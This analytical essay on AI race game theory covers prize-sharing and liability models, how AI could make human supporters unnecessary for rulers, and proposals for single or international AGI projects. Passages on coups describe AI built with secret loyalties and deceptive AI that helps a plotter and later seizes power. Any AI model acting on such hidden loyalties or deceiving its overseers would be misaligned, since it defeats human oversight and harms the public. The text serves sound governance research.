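Deployment would be worthwhile in its own right only if *V* were above 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region", where a rational party deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Deployment is worthwhile for the two parties together only if *V* is above 220, because each loses 100 in a catastrophe. If *D* were ten times as large, the parties would still deploy at 20, and the region would extend to 1,020.

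In a stable nuclear standoff, a state survives if it doesn't launch first, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. But in Tan's model, waiting offers no protection against a rival's accident.

The cancellation depends on both parties being equally safe, but developers often think they are more careful than their rivals. If a party gives its own AI a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's AI only 40%, its trigger falls from 20 to 0. Fear of a catastrophe then makes it *more* eager to go first, so Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but limited AI disaster, would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. The formula also implies, though Tan doesn't emphasise it, that a party that considered its rival safer would have an extra reason to hold back.

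### How much sharing would be enough

Prize-sharing raises the trigger because it makes second place less bad:

| Loser's share | *V* at which a party deploys | *V* at which deploying is worthwhile for that party |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 20 | 120 |
| **20%** | 33 | 150 |
| **40%** | 100 | 200 |
| **45.5%** | 220 | 220 |

At 45.5% the suicide region closes, and the parties deploy only when it benefits them jointly. With an even split, neither gains anything by going first. The general formula for the critical share is

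*S*\* = (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)

The share approaches one half as the catastrophe gets worse. If *D* is 1,000, it is 49.5%.

Guaranteeing the loser 20% therefore looks much weaker as a safety measure. Such a deal can still be worth signing for the sake of fairness, but both parties might gladly sign it and then race almost as hard as before.

Tan's other remedy is private liability, a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe AI. Because the rival doesn't pay it, the penalty doesn't cancel out when a party compares deploying with waiting. In the example, a penalty of 2*D* raises the trigger to 220. A party that deploys at that point still expects to lose 50, but it would also lose 50 by waiting. Liability therefore protects the two parties' combined interests without making deployment worthwhile for the deployer, whereas prize-sharing does both.

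Nobody could collect a penalty after a global catastrophe, so Tan proposes that developers post collateral beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of such a catastrophe, but suggests that smaller penalties would still help somewhat. Finding someone who could hold a superpower's collateral, and keep it after a violation, is a harder problem.

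In the model, monitoring can make a race safer or more dangerous. A leader that sees that its rival is years behind has time to be careful, but a party that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing.

Other kinds of cooperation could backfire. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends Tan's payoffs to any number of developers. It warns that cooperation between them increases the expected damage if it speeds up deployment and they pay no fee for the extra risk.

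### Models in which shared danger helps

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a very different conclusion about catastrophes. In their model, which they built at the American research organisation RAND, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If *either* accelerates, both lose *c*. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates still has a chance *x* of getting there first, where *x* is less than one half. Mutual restraint is stable if

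(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 0 and *x* is 20%. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, a gain worth 30. If *c* is 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If *c* is 40, a country that expects its rival to hold back gets 50 by holding back too, but only 40 by accelerating.

Mutual acceleration also remains stable, so the countries are now in a stag hunt. In the example, each country holds back only if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above 30/*c*. That threshold is 75% when *c* is 40 and 30% when *c* is 100. A worse catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier here, whereas in Tan's model it doesn't change what the parties do.

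Sharing is also more effective. With *c* back at 20, if the winner promises 20 of its 100 to the loser, accelerating alone is worth only 0.3 × (80 − 20) = 18, so restraint becomes stable. The countries would still need to be 90% confident in each other, though a 30% share would reduce that to 60%.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race makes war between great powers more likely, and states that put survival first should want to avoid the race.

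These models differ mainly in what happens if a party holds back. In the RAND model, mutual restraint prevents the catastrophe. Tan assumes that someone is about to deploy, so a party that holds back only lets its rival take the same risk. Tan also notes that Abraham and colleagues cover the choice before a race begins, while Tan covers a race already under way. If both are right, a warning about catastrophe could help a lot early on but hardly at all at the end.

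Each model also leaves out something important. Tan lets π rise with time spent on safety research, but derives the triggers by comparing payoffs at a single moment, so the parties never weigh the benefit of waiting for π to rise. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the danger, and acknowledge that different perceptions would change the countries' choices. Governments currently seem far from agreeing, so I would not put much weight on the exact thresholds in either model.

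Tan's assumption that the loser gets nothing is also open to doubt. Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would probably not allow a reliable first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against its weapons. A loser with nuclear weapons might therefore keep quite a lot of the value. If it kept 30%, Tan's trigger would rise from 20 to 50 without any treaty. That would slow the race only if leaders believed it, a point Karl Mueller makes in the same collection.

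### Whether repetition helps

Countries make many decisions on the way to AGI, and each can respond to the other's last one. Abraham and colleagues model this as a series of rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. If one country accelerates, its rival accelerates in every later round.

If we ignore what the countries earn before AGI arrives, the country that cheats gains its 30 only if AGI arrives before the rival can respond. With *c* at 20, restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving that soon is below two thirds. By contrast, when the countries made only a single decision, a *c* of 20 was too small to prevent acceleration. Restraint holds only if each country can detect what the other is doing, and it is less likely to hold if AGI could arrive suddenly.

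*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper on the United States and China, finds instead that repetition intensifies the rivalry. In the simplest version of the model, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries adopt a policy of sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a preemptive strike also makes things worse.

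The two results may be compatible, because a wonder weapon or a successful first strike could leave the victim of cheating unable to punish the cheater. Root also finds that accumulating risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. So in both RAND models, shared danger could lead rivals to cooperate.

### If the winner might not pay

All the calculations about sharing so far assume that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues recognise that a company with windfall profits might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They find that companies rarely want to withdraw from the clause after learning who is ahead, but those companies are still racing and still have a disaster to avoid. Paying gives no further protection to a company that has already won safely.

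The table shows how much this matters if everyone has the same doubt about whether the winner will pay. It covers three of the earlier examples: a Windfall Clause that pledges half the prize, an even split in Tan's model, and a 20% share in the RAND model with *c* at 20.

| Chance that the winner pays | Safety under the Windfall Clause | *V* at which a party deploys in Tan's model | Is restraint stable in the RAND model? |
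|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 0.64 | No trigger | Yes |
| **80%** | 0.56 | 100 | No |
| **50%** | 0.48 | 40 | No |
| **0%** | 0.40 | 20 | No |

An unreliable Windfall Clause still helps somewhat, but Tan's result depends much more on whether the parties expect the winner to share. The trigger stays at 220 or above only if they think the winner is at least 91% likely to honor an even split. A party that trusted its rival to share but planned to cheat if it won would deploy at 40.

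The winner is probably least likely to share the prize when a promise to share is most needed to slow the race. Tan's race is so fierce because the winner would dominate the loser completely, but a winner that powerful could also ignore a treaty. Calling prize-sharing a treaty mechanism, as Tan does, doesn't solve this commitment problem. If the winner's advantage is smaller, the loser may be able to insist on its share, but the parties also have less reason to race. Promised sharing therefore seems most useful between these extremes, when winning matters a great deal but others could still hold the winner to its promise.

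### What simulation games add

Real governments might not reason like the players in these models, and simulation games let researchers watch people make similar choices. The best-known example for AI is probably Intelligence Rising, a strategy game from 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators.

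Facilitators who have watched many groups play may notice patterns that a modeller would miss. But their impressions can't give a reliable rate of cooperation, because three people may remember the dramatic games best. The designers also made the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so if players come away thinking that races are dangerous, this could reflect the game's rules.

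In RAND's exercises, participants played senior American officials advising the president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on the Two Moonshots scenario after six runs. Participants learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for direct support.

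Participants disagreed about the same quantities that distinguish the formal models. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. People who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to quickly assess whether such an advantage was real.

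This modestly supports the view that beliefs about *A* − *B* and *c* drive decisions. It provides no evidence about how often rivals cooperate, because every participant was advising the same side. A recommendation to seek an understanding with China does not show that China would accept one. Another exercise, Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times with different participants, is even less relevant to sharing. It began with a huge cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute.

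Ten runs of two scenarios is a small sample, the scenarios were not about sharing, and the participants faced no consequences for their advice. A better test would put different people in charge of each side, let them negotiate a sharing deal, and then give the winner a real opportunity to break it.

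## Theory: why rulers need other people, and what automation changes

If one party wins the race and breaks its promises, everyone else's position will depend on what the winner still needs from them. Until now every ruler has needed a great deal from other people, if only because one person can't guard a palace, collect taxes and grow food at the same time.

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written in the early 1550s when he was a student in France, La Boétie asked why whole nations endure a tyrant "who has no other power than the power they give him". His answer was that a pyramid of people profit from the tyranny. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear and share in his plunder. Six hundred profit under those six, six thousand under the six hundred, and so on, until millions have some stake in the regime. He didn't think weapons explained the tyrant's hold on power, since by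 his account more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards.

The tyrant can do nothing if the members of the pyramid stop cooperating, which gives them leverage. They rarely stop, because the tyrant uses some subjects to control others. This account is an early description of divide and conquer.

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, he wrote, but he had to persuade his own guards. On this view, a ruler can coerce almost everyone but still needs the willing support of the people who do the coercing. With an army of obedient machines, he would no longer need that support.

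### How many people a ruler has to please

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed a more precise version in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their terms, the *selectorate* is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The winning coalition might be a few officers in a military regime, or close to half of the voters in a democracy.

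Suppose a ruler has 1,000 to spend, either on cash for the coalition or on flood defences worth 1 to every citizen. With a coalition of 10, cash is worth 100 to each member, so the ruler pays cash and doesn't build the defences. With a coalition of 10,000, cash is worth only 0.1 to each member, so the defences are a better way to keep their support. The defences also benefit people outside the coalition, so ordinary people gain from living under a ruler who needs many supporters.

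The theory also explains why members of a small coalition tend to stay loyal. If a leader needs 10 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000, a member who helps a rival to power has only about a 1% chance of a place in the rival's coalition, because the rival can choose from so many others.

The coalition a ruler needs shrinks with each supporter a machine can replace. A ruler who needed nobody would have no political reason to spend anything on anyone, and would share only out of kindness.

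### Agreeing when to resist

Supporters can bring a ruler down only if enough of them act. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast modelled a ruler who faces two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler falls if both groups resist but survives if only one does. This lets the ruler violate A's rights while either leaving B alone or buying B off.

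Suppose the ruler attacks group A's rights, and A can't win without group B's help. A group loses 3 units of welfare if it loses its rights, and 1 unit if it resists. If B considers only this attack, it does better by staying out, since it would lose 1 unit defending someone else's rights. But the ruler might attack B next, and A might help B then only if B helps A now. In that later attack, joint resistance would save B 3 units and use up 1, a net gain of 2. Helping A now uses up 1 unit, so B does better by helping if it thinks the chance of a later attack is above 50%.

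The groups also have to agree on what counts as a violation. Weingast thought constitutions help because they set clear limits, so everyone can see when the ruler crosses them. But a shared rule is useful only if the groups would win by acting together. Advanced AI could make a constitution unenforceable, without any change to its text, by enabling the ruler to defeat the groups even when they act together.

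Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), treats a military coup as a similar coordination problem among soldiers. Most officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid a civil war within the army, so each tries to do what the others will do. Plotters therefore try to make their success look certain, for example by seizing the main radio station and announcing that the government has fallen.

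This helps explain how tiny forces can take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) mentions the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and the 10 soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. If Singh is right, ordinary people can influence a coup mainly by changing what soldiers expect of one another. A huge crowd in the capital might do this even if it couldn't defeat a single battalion.

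### How AI could make supporters unnecessary

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors for coups. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are *singularly loyal*, obeying only those leaders. AI systems could have *secret loyalties*, appearing to serve an institution but really serving someone else. And a few people could have *exclusive access* to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design.

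Singular loyalty makes human supporters unnecessary. Secret loyalties hide the threat, since other people believe the systems are under lawful command and see nothing to resist. Exclusive access could let a plotter outwit opponents even while people still staff the army and civil service. It also worsens the other two dangers, because outsiders with weaker AI would struggle to detect a hidden loyalty.

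All of this requires AI much more capable than anything that existed when the report came out in April 2025. Singular and secret loyalties would also matter much less if governments and armies didn't deploy the systems widely.

80,000 Hours considers how a small group might end up making all the important decisions about the future, which would take more than a coup in one country. It describes three routes:

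- In a power grab, someone uses AI to seize control of existing institutions.
- Economic forces could make a company or country so rich that it can bypass those institutions.
- Epistemic interference means that most people become less able to understand what is happening and coordinate in their own interests.

The economic route might not involve any illegal act. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world income. Suppose a country with exactly a quarter grew by 30% a year because of AI, while the rest of the world grew by 3%. It would have more than half of world income after 5 years and 99% after 25. It would need to keep its monopoly on AI for most of those 25 years, while other countries saw their position get worse every year. So I think this route is less likely than a power grab to reach 99%, but having half of world income might make a power grab much easier.

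The experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which route matters most. 80,000 Hours itself worries most about combinations of routes, since wealth can buy influence over what people believe, and a confused public is slower to object to a power grab.

### Work that people can refuse to do

A strike works when the ruler needs something that only the strikers can supply. Davidson and colleagues warn that a ruler could defeat strikes by replacing the strikers with AI. In the legal theory article *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) describes AI development as a bet that the value of human labour will decline.

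Partial automation might hardly reduce the combined leverage of workers, but it would change who has it. Suppose an economy depends on 100 tasks and stops if any one of them stops. If AI does 95 of them, the people who do the other 5 can still stop the economy, but everyone else has lost that power. Those people may be only 2% of the workforce, few enough that the ruler can afford to pay them extremely well.

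Labour would lose all its leverage only if machines could do every task that the ruler can't go without for as long as a strike might last. That includes a lot of physical work, such as running power stations, repairing data centres, and making and transporting spare parts. A ruler who doesn't care whether schools and restaurants close has less to automate. Stockpiles also help the ruler, because strikers may run out of food before the data centres run out of parts.

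### Soldiers and officials who can refuse orders

Davidson and colleagues write that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Machines could remove this check long before they replaced every soldier.

In the earlier example, a controller orders ten military commanders to suppress a protest, and each refuses only if they think the chance of stopping the order is above two thirds. Suppose seven refusals are enough to stop it, and each human commander thinks every other one is 90% likely to refuse. The controller then replaces some of the commanders with AI systems that always obey.

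| Commands under AI | Chance that a commander's refusal succeeds | What the human commanders do |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 99% | Refuse |
| **1** | 96% | Refuse |
| **2** | 85% | Refuse |
| **3** | 53% | Obey |
| **4 or more** | 0% | Obey |

The check fails once the controller has automated three of the ten commands. Little seems to change after the first two, so observers might conclude that automating the army was harmless.

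The result depends on all the AI commands answering to the same person. If they answered to three different officers, the controller would still have to win those officers over. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend that no individual direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces buy their systems from several independent suppliers.

Officials who refuse an order also warn everyone else. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than do it. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations had already alerted the country. An AI official that quietly obeyed would have given no such warning.

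So a ruler would need far less than full automation. They would have to automate only enough of the armed forces to defeat or deter the units that might refuse orders, and enough of the bureaucracy to find, arrest and prosecute opponents.

### Money that comes from taxpayers

Governments funded by taxes on people's work have a selfish reason to keep those people healthy, educated and reasonably content. 80,000 Hours argues that this reason would disappear if AI companies provided the vast majority of government revenue. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments that get their money from natural resources become less accountable to citizens.

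Suppose a government takes 30% of an annual output of 1,000 and is considering a campaign of repression that would make workers a third less productive. If people produce everything, the campaign costs the government 100 a year in lost revenue. If AI produces 90% of the output, the campaign costs only 10. A government willing to pay up to 50 a year to silence its critics would do so only in the second case.

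A government that taxes AI companies still depends on those companies, and if they earn their money by selling to households, for example through subscriptions, they depend on households having money to spend. Taxpayers lose their leverage completely only when the ruler can get energy, materials and weapons without selling anything to the public, as a controller that owned automated mines, factories and power stations could.

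### Knowing what is happening

Workers and soldiers can't use their leverage if they don't know what the ruler is doing or can't find one another. 80,000 Hours worries about secrecy and rapid progress, and also that people may come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that made them. Those with the best AI could also run persuasion campaigns tailored to each legislator. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it is unclear how well such campaigns would work, since people may already be fairly good at resisting persuasion.

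Automation is further along in surveillance. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in the United Kingdom and a surveillance platform in China. They say that AI has dramatically reduced the labour that surveillance requires. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies. For example, authorities pooled administrative data for police use, and operators complied so poorly with safeguards that human oversight meant little.

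The finding about oversight suggests that a check can disappear even when the people meant to provide it keep their jobs. An officer who approves whatever the system recommends doesn't restrain whoever directs it. But Sania and colleagues compared how the systems work, so their study can't show how much harder it has become to organise a protest.

To remove this source of leverage, a ruler would need AI that can monitor most communication, pick out likely organisers, and influence what people believe about each other. In Singh's account, influencing these beliefs could be enough on its own. Davidson and colleagues imagine plotters hacking an AI adviser that most of the army uses, so that it tells every officer at once that the coup already has broad support. Since none of this requires robots, people may lose the ability to organise long before their labour stops mattering.

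### Whether a ruler could trust AI

People who fear that AI might turn on them will be less willing to seize power with it, as 80,000 Hours points out. But human guards have always posed the same danger. La Boétie thought that their closest favourites had killed most past dictators. So a ruler would want to know whether AI guards are safer than human ones.

AI guards might well be more dangerous to a ruler than human guards, because copies of the same system can all fail together. Suppose a ruler falls if at least 6 of 10 guard units turn against him. If each human unit has a 10% chance of turning, independently of the others, his chance of falling is about 1 in 7,000. If all ten units run on a single AI system with a 2% chance of turning, his chance of falling is 1 in 50. This comparison understates the risk from human guards, since soldiers watch one another and may all turn at once. Even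 so, a cautious ruler might keep some human guards, who would then keep some of their leverage.

Davidson and colleagues think that someone could mistake deceptive AI for loyal AI, use it to stage a successful coup, and later lose power to it. I wouldn't rely on this danger to deter a reckless ruler, since people who attempt coups are probably more optimistic than average. Veitch argues that even the most authoritarian states may be unable to control AI, because it doesn't respond to legal sanctions. If he is right, rulers would lose power too, but citizens wouldn't regain it.

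AI systems could also refuse a ruler's illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues don't expect AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and they expect heavy pressure to make military systems follow the law. Such systems could make it easier for people to refuse too. If each of the ten commanders thought every other commander had only a 60% chance of refusing, each would put the chance of a successful refusal at 48%, and they would all obey. If AI systems that always refuse illegal orders replaced three of the commanders, that chance would rise to 82%, and the remaining seven would refuse.

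But someone has to decide what counts as illegal. In a constitutional crisis, authorities may disagree about the law, and leaders may be able to mislead an AI that knows little about recent events. The people who decide how to train a military AI may also be the ones it is supposed to restrain.

### Whether other people would stop it

Powerful people have the most to lose from someone else's power grab, and 80,000 Hours expects today's elites to fight hard to keep their positions. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies.

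Automation gives generals another reason not to help a plotter. A general who joins a coup wants to keep his position afterwards, but Davidson and colleagues note that AI could replace even loyal supporters, and the plotter can't credibly promise not to replace them. Here the commitment problem works in the public's favour, since a general who thought it through would refuse to help.

People who help a tyrant often don't think through where it might lead. La Boétie was amazed that courtiers kept seeking a tyrant's favour after so many of their predecessors had lost their fortunes and lives. He compared the tyrant to the lion in the fable, whose den had many tracks leading in and none leading out. A plotter can also ask for help in small steps that each seem harmless or even legal.

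Fear of a power grab might also cause one. 80,000 Hours warns of a scramble in which people try to seize power because they think everyone else is about to. Even if one plotter stopped another this way, everyone else would be little better off.

Resistance is most likely to succeed early, while the plotter still needs other people's help. Davidson and colleagues believe safeguards are useful even if a determined leader could eventually remove them. Many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so removing it might prevent most attempts.

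80,000 Hours suggests that AI could also help ordinary people by making government more transparent and helping them reason and coordinate. In the commanders' example, such tools might raise the commanders' confidence in one another. With no commands automated, an increase from 60% to 90% is enough to make them refuse rather than obey. But once the controller has automated four of the ten commands, only six commanders remain, so they can't reach the seven refusals needed, however confident they are. These tools would therefore do the most good while the controller still needs people's cooperation, and only if they aren't run by the people citizens need to resist.

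### Whether machines can replace soldiers

Coercion could be automated much later than office work, which mostly happens on computers, because arresting someone requires a body. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious about autonomous weapons, and say that robots will need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once production increases. If that is right, cost would not hold automation back for long once the robots worked well enough.

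A long lag would protect people from rule by one person better than from rule by a small group. If AI did most of the office work and provided most of the revenue, the ruler would still need soldiers but could ignore nearly everyone else. Selectorate theory predicts that such a ruler would pay the soldiers generously and neglect the public. Having civilian friends and relatives might restrain the soldiers, but that would protect the public much less than a ruler's need for the whole workforce.

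The lag might also be short. Armies that fear falling behind a rival could deploy autonomous weapons before they were confident in the safeguards. Someone could also bypass the existing army by building a private one. This used to take so many people that it was almost impossible to hide, but Davidson and colleagues argue that a company with automated research and factories might be able to do it quickly and in secret.

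They also describe an "executive coup" that involves no military AI. A head of state with exclusive access to the best AI wins landslide elections, prosecutes opponents selectively, and uses a staged emergency to claim new powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, no meaningful opposition is left. The army could still be made up of human soldiers throughout, but they would protect the public only if they were given an order they recognised they should refuse.

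## Theory: whether sole control cures coordination failure or makes it worse

One remedy for poor coordination is to have fewer parties that need to coordinate, so some plans for governing AI would put all advanced development into a single project. Other people think that people who can't act together would never manage to restrain whoever ran such a project, so it would be safer not to create one.

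### The case for a single project

A developer without competitors can take as long as it likes on safety. In the race models, adding teams makes a disaster more likely and a longer lead makes it less likely, so a project with no rivals should be the safest.

A single project might also keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. This matters most if AI helps attackers much more than defenders, for example by making it easy to design new pathogens. Suppose everyone who holds such a system has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, through malice or by accident. With 100 independent holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is about 63%. Even if 99 of them are careful, one careless holder can still cause a catastrophe. On this view, some authority has to prevent most people from ever building the technology.

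The same authority could settle disputes. Two states that don't trust each other's promises could rely on a third party strong enough to punish either, and a singleton in Bostrom's sense would by definition be that strong.

These benefits require very different amounts of power. A government only has to merge its own companies to end a race between them. It has to control what every other country builds to stop proliferation, and it needs something close to a decisive strategic advantage to enforce promises between great powers. So two of the main arguments for centralisation work only if the project could dominate everyone else, in which case nobody could enforce the project's own promises.

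### What merging the projects would change

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a more modest plan, in which Western countries merge their projects but China keeps its own. Forethought expects this to reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by much. Regulation could achieve some of the same reduction. Competition can also encourage safety, because companies scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

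The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose pooling the West's chips turned a six-month lead into a one-year lead. The project could then use the time gained by moving faster early on to pause for a year at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects and win back the six months. It might also try harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. With the weights and enough chips, it could run the model itself. And politicians who had justified the Western merger as a way to beat China might find it hard to pause at all.

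The merger would more predictably concentrate power. Forethought points out that rival developers have the expertise and motive to expose a competitor's wrongdoing. Suppose the leading developer has built a secret loyalty into its AI, and each of four rivals has an independent 30% chance of discovering it. There is then a 76% chance that at least one will, but after the merger there would be no rivals left to discover it. The merger would also remove the commercial pressure to sell the best systems to everyone else, and it would tie the project more closely to the government.

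A well-designed project could have checks and balances, but Forethought doubts that they would hold once the project was very powerful. It tentatively concludes that centralisation is probably bad on balance. That conclusion depends partly on putting the chance of disaster from AI with unintended goals below 10%. Someone could reasonably prefer a single project if they thought that such a disaster, or the spread of AI-designed weapons, was much more likely.

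Forethought also doubts that centralisation is inevitable. If training an AGI costs 100 and the market is worth 250, two developers can split the market and each still make a profit of 25. Governments could stop the leader from pulling too far ahead by requiring it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best one.

A single controller could also do a lot of damage without bad intentions. A government with a disastrous policy can usually see that some neighbouring countries are doing better, but a controller with no equals has nobody to compare itself with, and the people who depend on it have good reason to hide bad news from it. Most people are considerate partly because they need other people's help and good opinion. A controller would need much less of either, so its initial good intentions are weak evidence of how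 it would behave later.

### Racing for sole control

Even if a benevolent controller would be good, trying to become one could be very dangerous. Katzke and Futerman grant the usual reason for racing China to superintelligence, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But they also describe three dangers the United States would have to overcome.

A US project to gain sole control of powerful AI would first have to contend with other states. If China can steal the project's research, it can keep pace, and the United States gains no lead. If it can't, it has a reason to attack before the project is finished. The United States could avoid this dilemma if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no need to race. It could try to hide the project, but one this large would be very hard to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but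 that would mean the race was close and nobody had time to be careful.

The next danger is losing control of the AI. A superintelligence would probably have to improve extremely quickly to overpower every army and every other AI system. Such rapid improvement would give its developers very little time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

The last danger is that an American victory could destroy the liberal democracy that supporters of the race want to protect. If a few people run a system that can defeat China's armed forces, they can probably overpower their own country's courts and legislature too. They would also have built it quickly, in secret and without consulting the public.

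Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make a similar case and describe further ways a race could lead to war. A nuclear power falling behind might let AI make its launch decisions. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two sides could each believe they were ahead.

Katzke and Futerman think that states can avoid the race even if they can't verify restraint perfectly. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is better when

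10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

which means that *p* only has to be above one ninth, or about 11%.

This seems too optimistic, because holding back alone is only slightly worse than mutual racing in the example. Katzke and Futerman elsewhere treat being at a rival's mercy as a worst case, as bad for a state as human extinction. If holding back alone is worth −40, each state has to be 84% confident that the other will hold back. If mutual racing is worth −35, perhaps because it usually ends in war, the threshold falls to 38%. So how much verification states need depends on whether they think a race is nearly as bad as losing one.

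States often reject arms control because inspectors might learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would be less of a problem for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see and that a state could keep separate from its military ones. They concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing power.

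### One project owned by several countries

Countries could also try to get the benefits of a single project without giving any one of them sole control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an organisation modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. Its nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban training cutting-edge models outside the project.

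The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and whether to release its weights, would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision.

The proposal would restrain the United States through physical and technical controls as well as votes. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed.

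This would still require a lot of coordination. The founders would have to agree on terms, stop their own companies from competing, and keep the kill switches working. The American government would have to accept limits that it could avoid by building AGI alone. Forethought suggests that the other countries could first form a coalition and threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, but each of those countries might be tempted to make a separate deal with Washington. To keep countries outside the project from racing or attacking, the founders would also have to offer them cheap access, equity and a promise to respect their sovereignty. That promise has the usual commitment problem, because the project could break it once it had AGI.

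The proposal's author favours it only tentatively, and worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and the concentration of power. The project would also give most of the world's population very little influence. China could join later but would not be a founder, so the project might intensify the rivalry it was supposed to end.

A more basic weakness of the kill switches is that they protect the other founders only while the AI runs in data centres they know about. A government that had secretly copied the weights to another site could ignore the switches. If it had also built up its own supply of chips, the threat to withhold new ones would be much weaker too.

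Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a strategically important technology, and that the United States and its allies gained more this way than they would have if the United States had acted alone. But owning communications satellites didn't let any member overpower the others. So Intelsat's success is good evidence that allies can share costs and profits, but much weaker evidence that they could hold each other to an agreement about superintelligence.

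Having several owners makes it less likely that one person will become a dictator, but it doesn't protect countries outside the project, and a joint project might be more dangerous to them than a national one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. Its board would have the final say over what the AI does and, if the AI improved quickly enough, over everything else. A company is the least likely to become one, because its own government could take it over. A group of allied governments could be the hardest to stop, since it would have more military power than any single member and might include the whole chip supply chain.

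Partly for this reason, Forethought recommends that the project's constitution expire after a set number of years, so that people can design a permanent one when they know more. It also recommends fixing each country's share of the votes, so that no country can gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Renegotiation when the constitution expires would still favour whichever member had grown strongest.

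### Several powers that can sabotage one another

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose an arrangement that requires much less trust, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If any state bids for sole control, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Each state knows this, so none tries. The sabotage might begin with cyberattacks or tampering with the model, and escalate to destroying data centres.

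Nuclear deterrence threatens an attacker with retaliation after the attack. But if the owner of a working AGI would dominate everyone else, as Tan assumes, rivals would have to act before the AGI exists.

The deterrence proposal has an advantage over a treaty because states already have a selfish reason to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. They think the right measures could turn this impulse to respond into stable deterrence.

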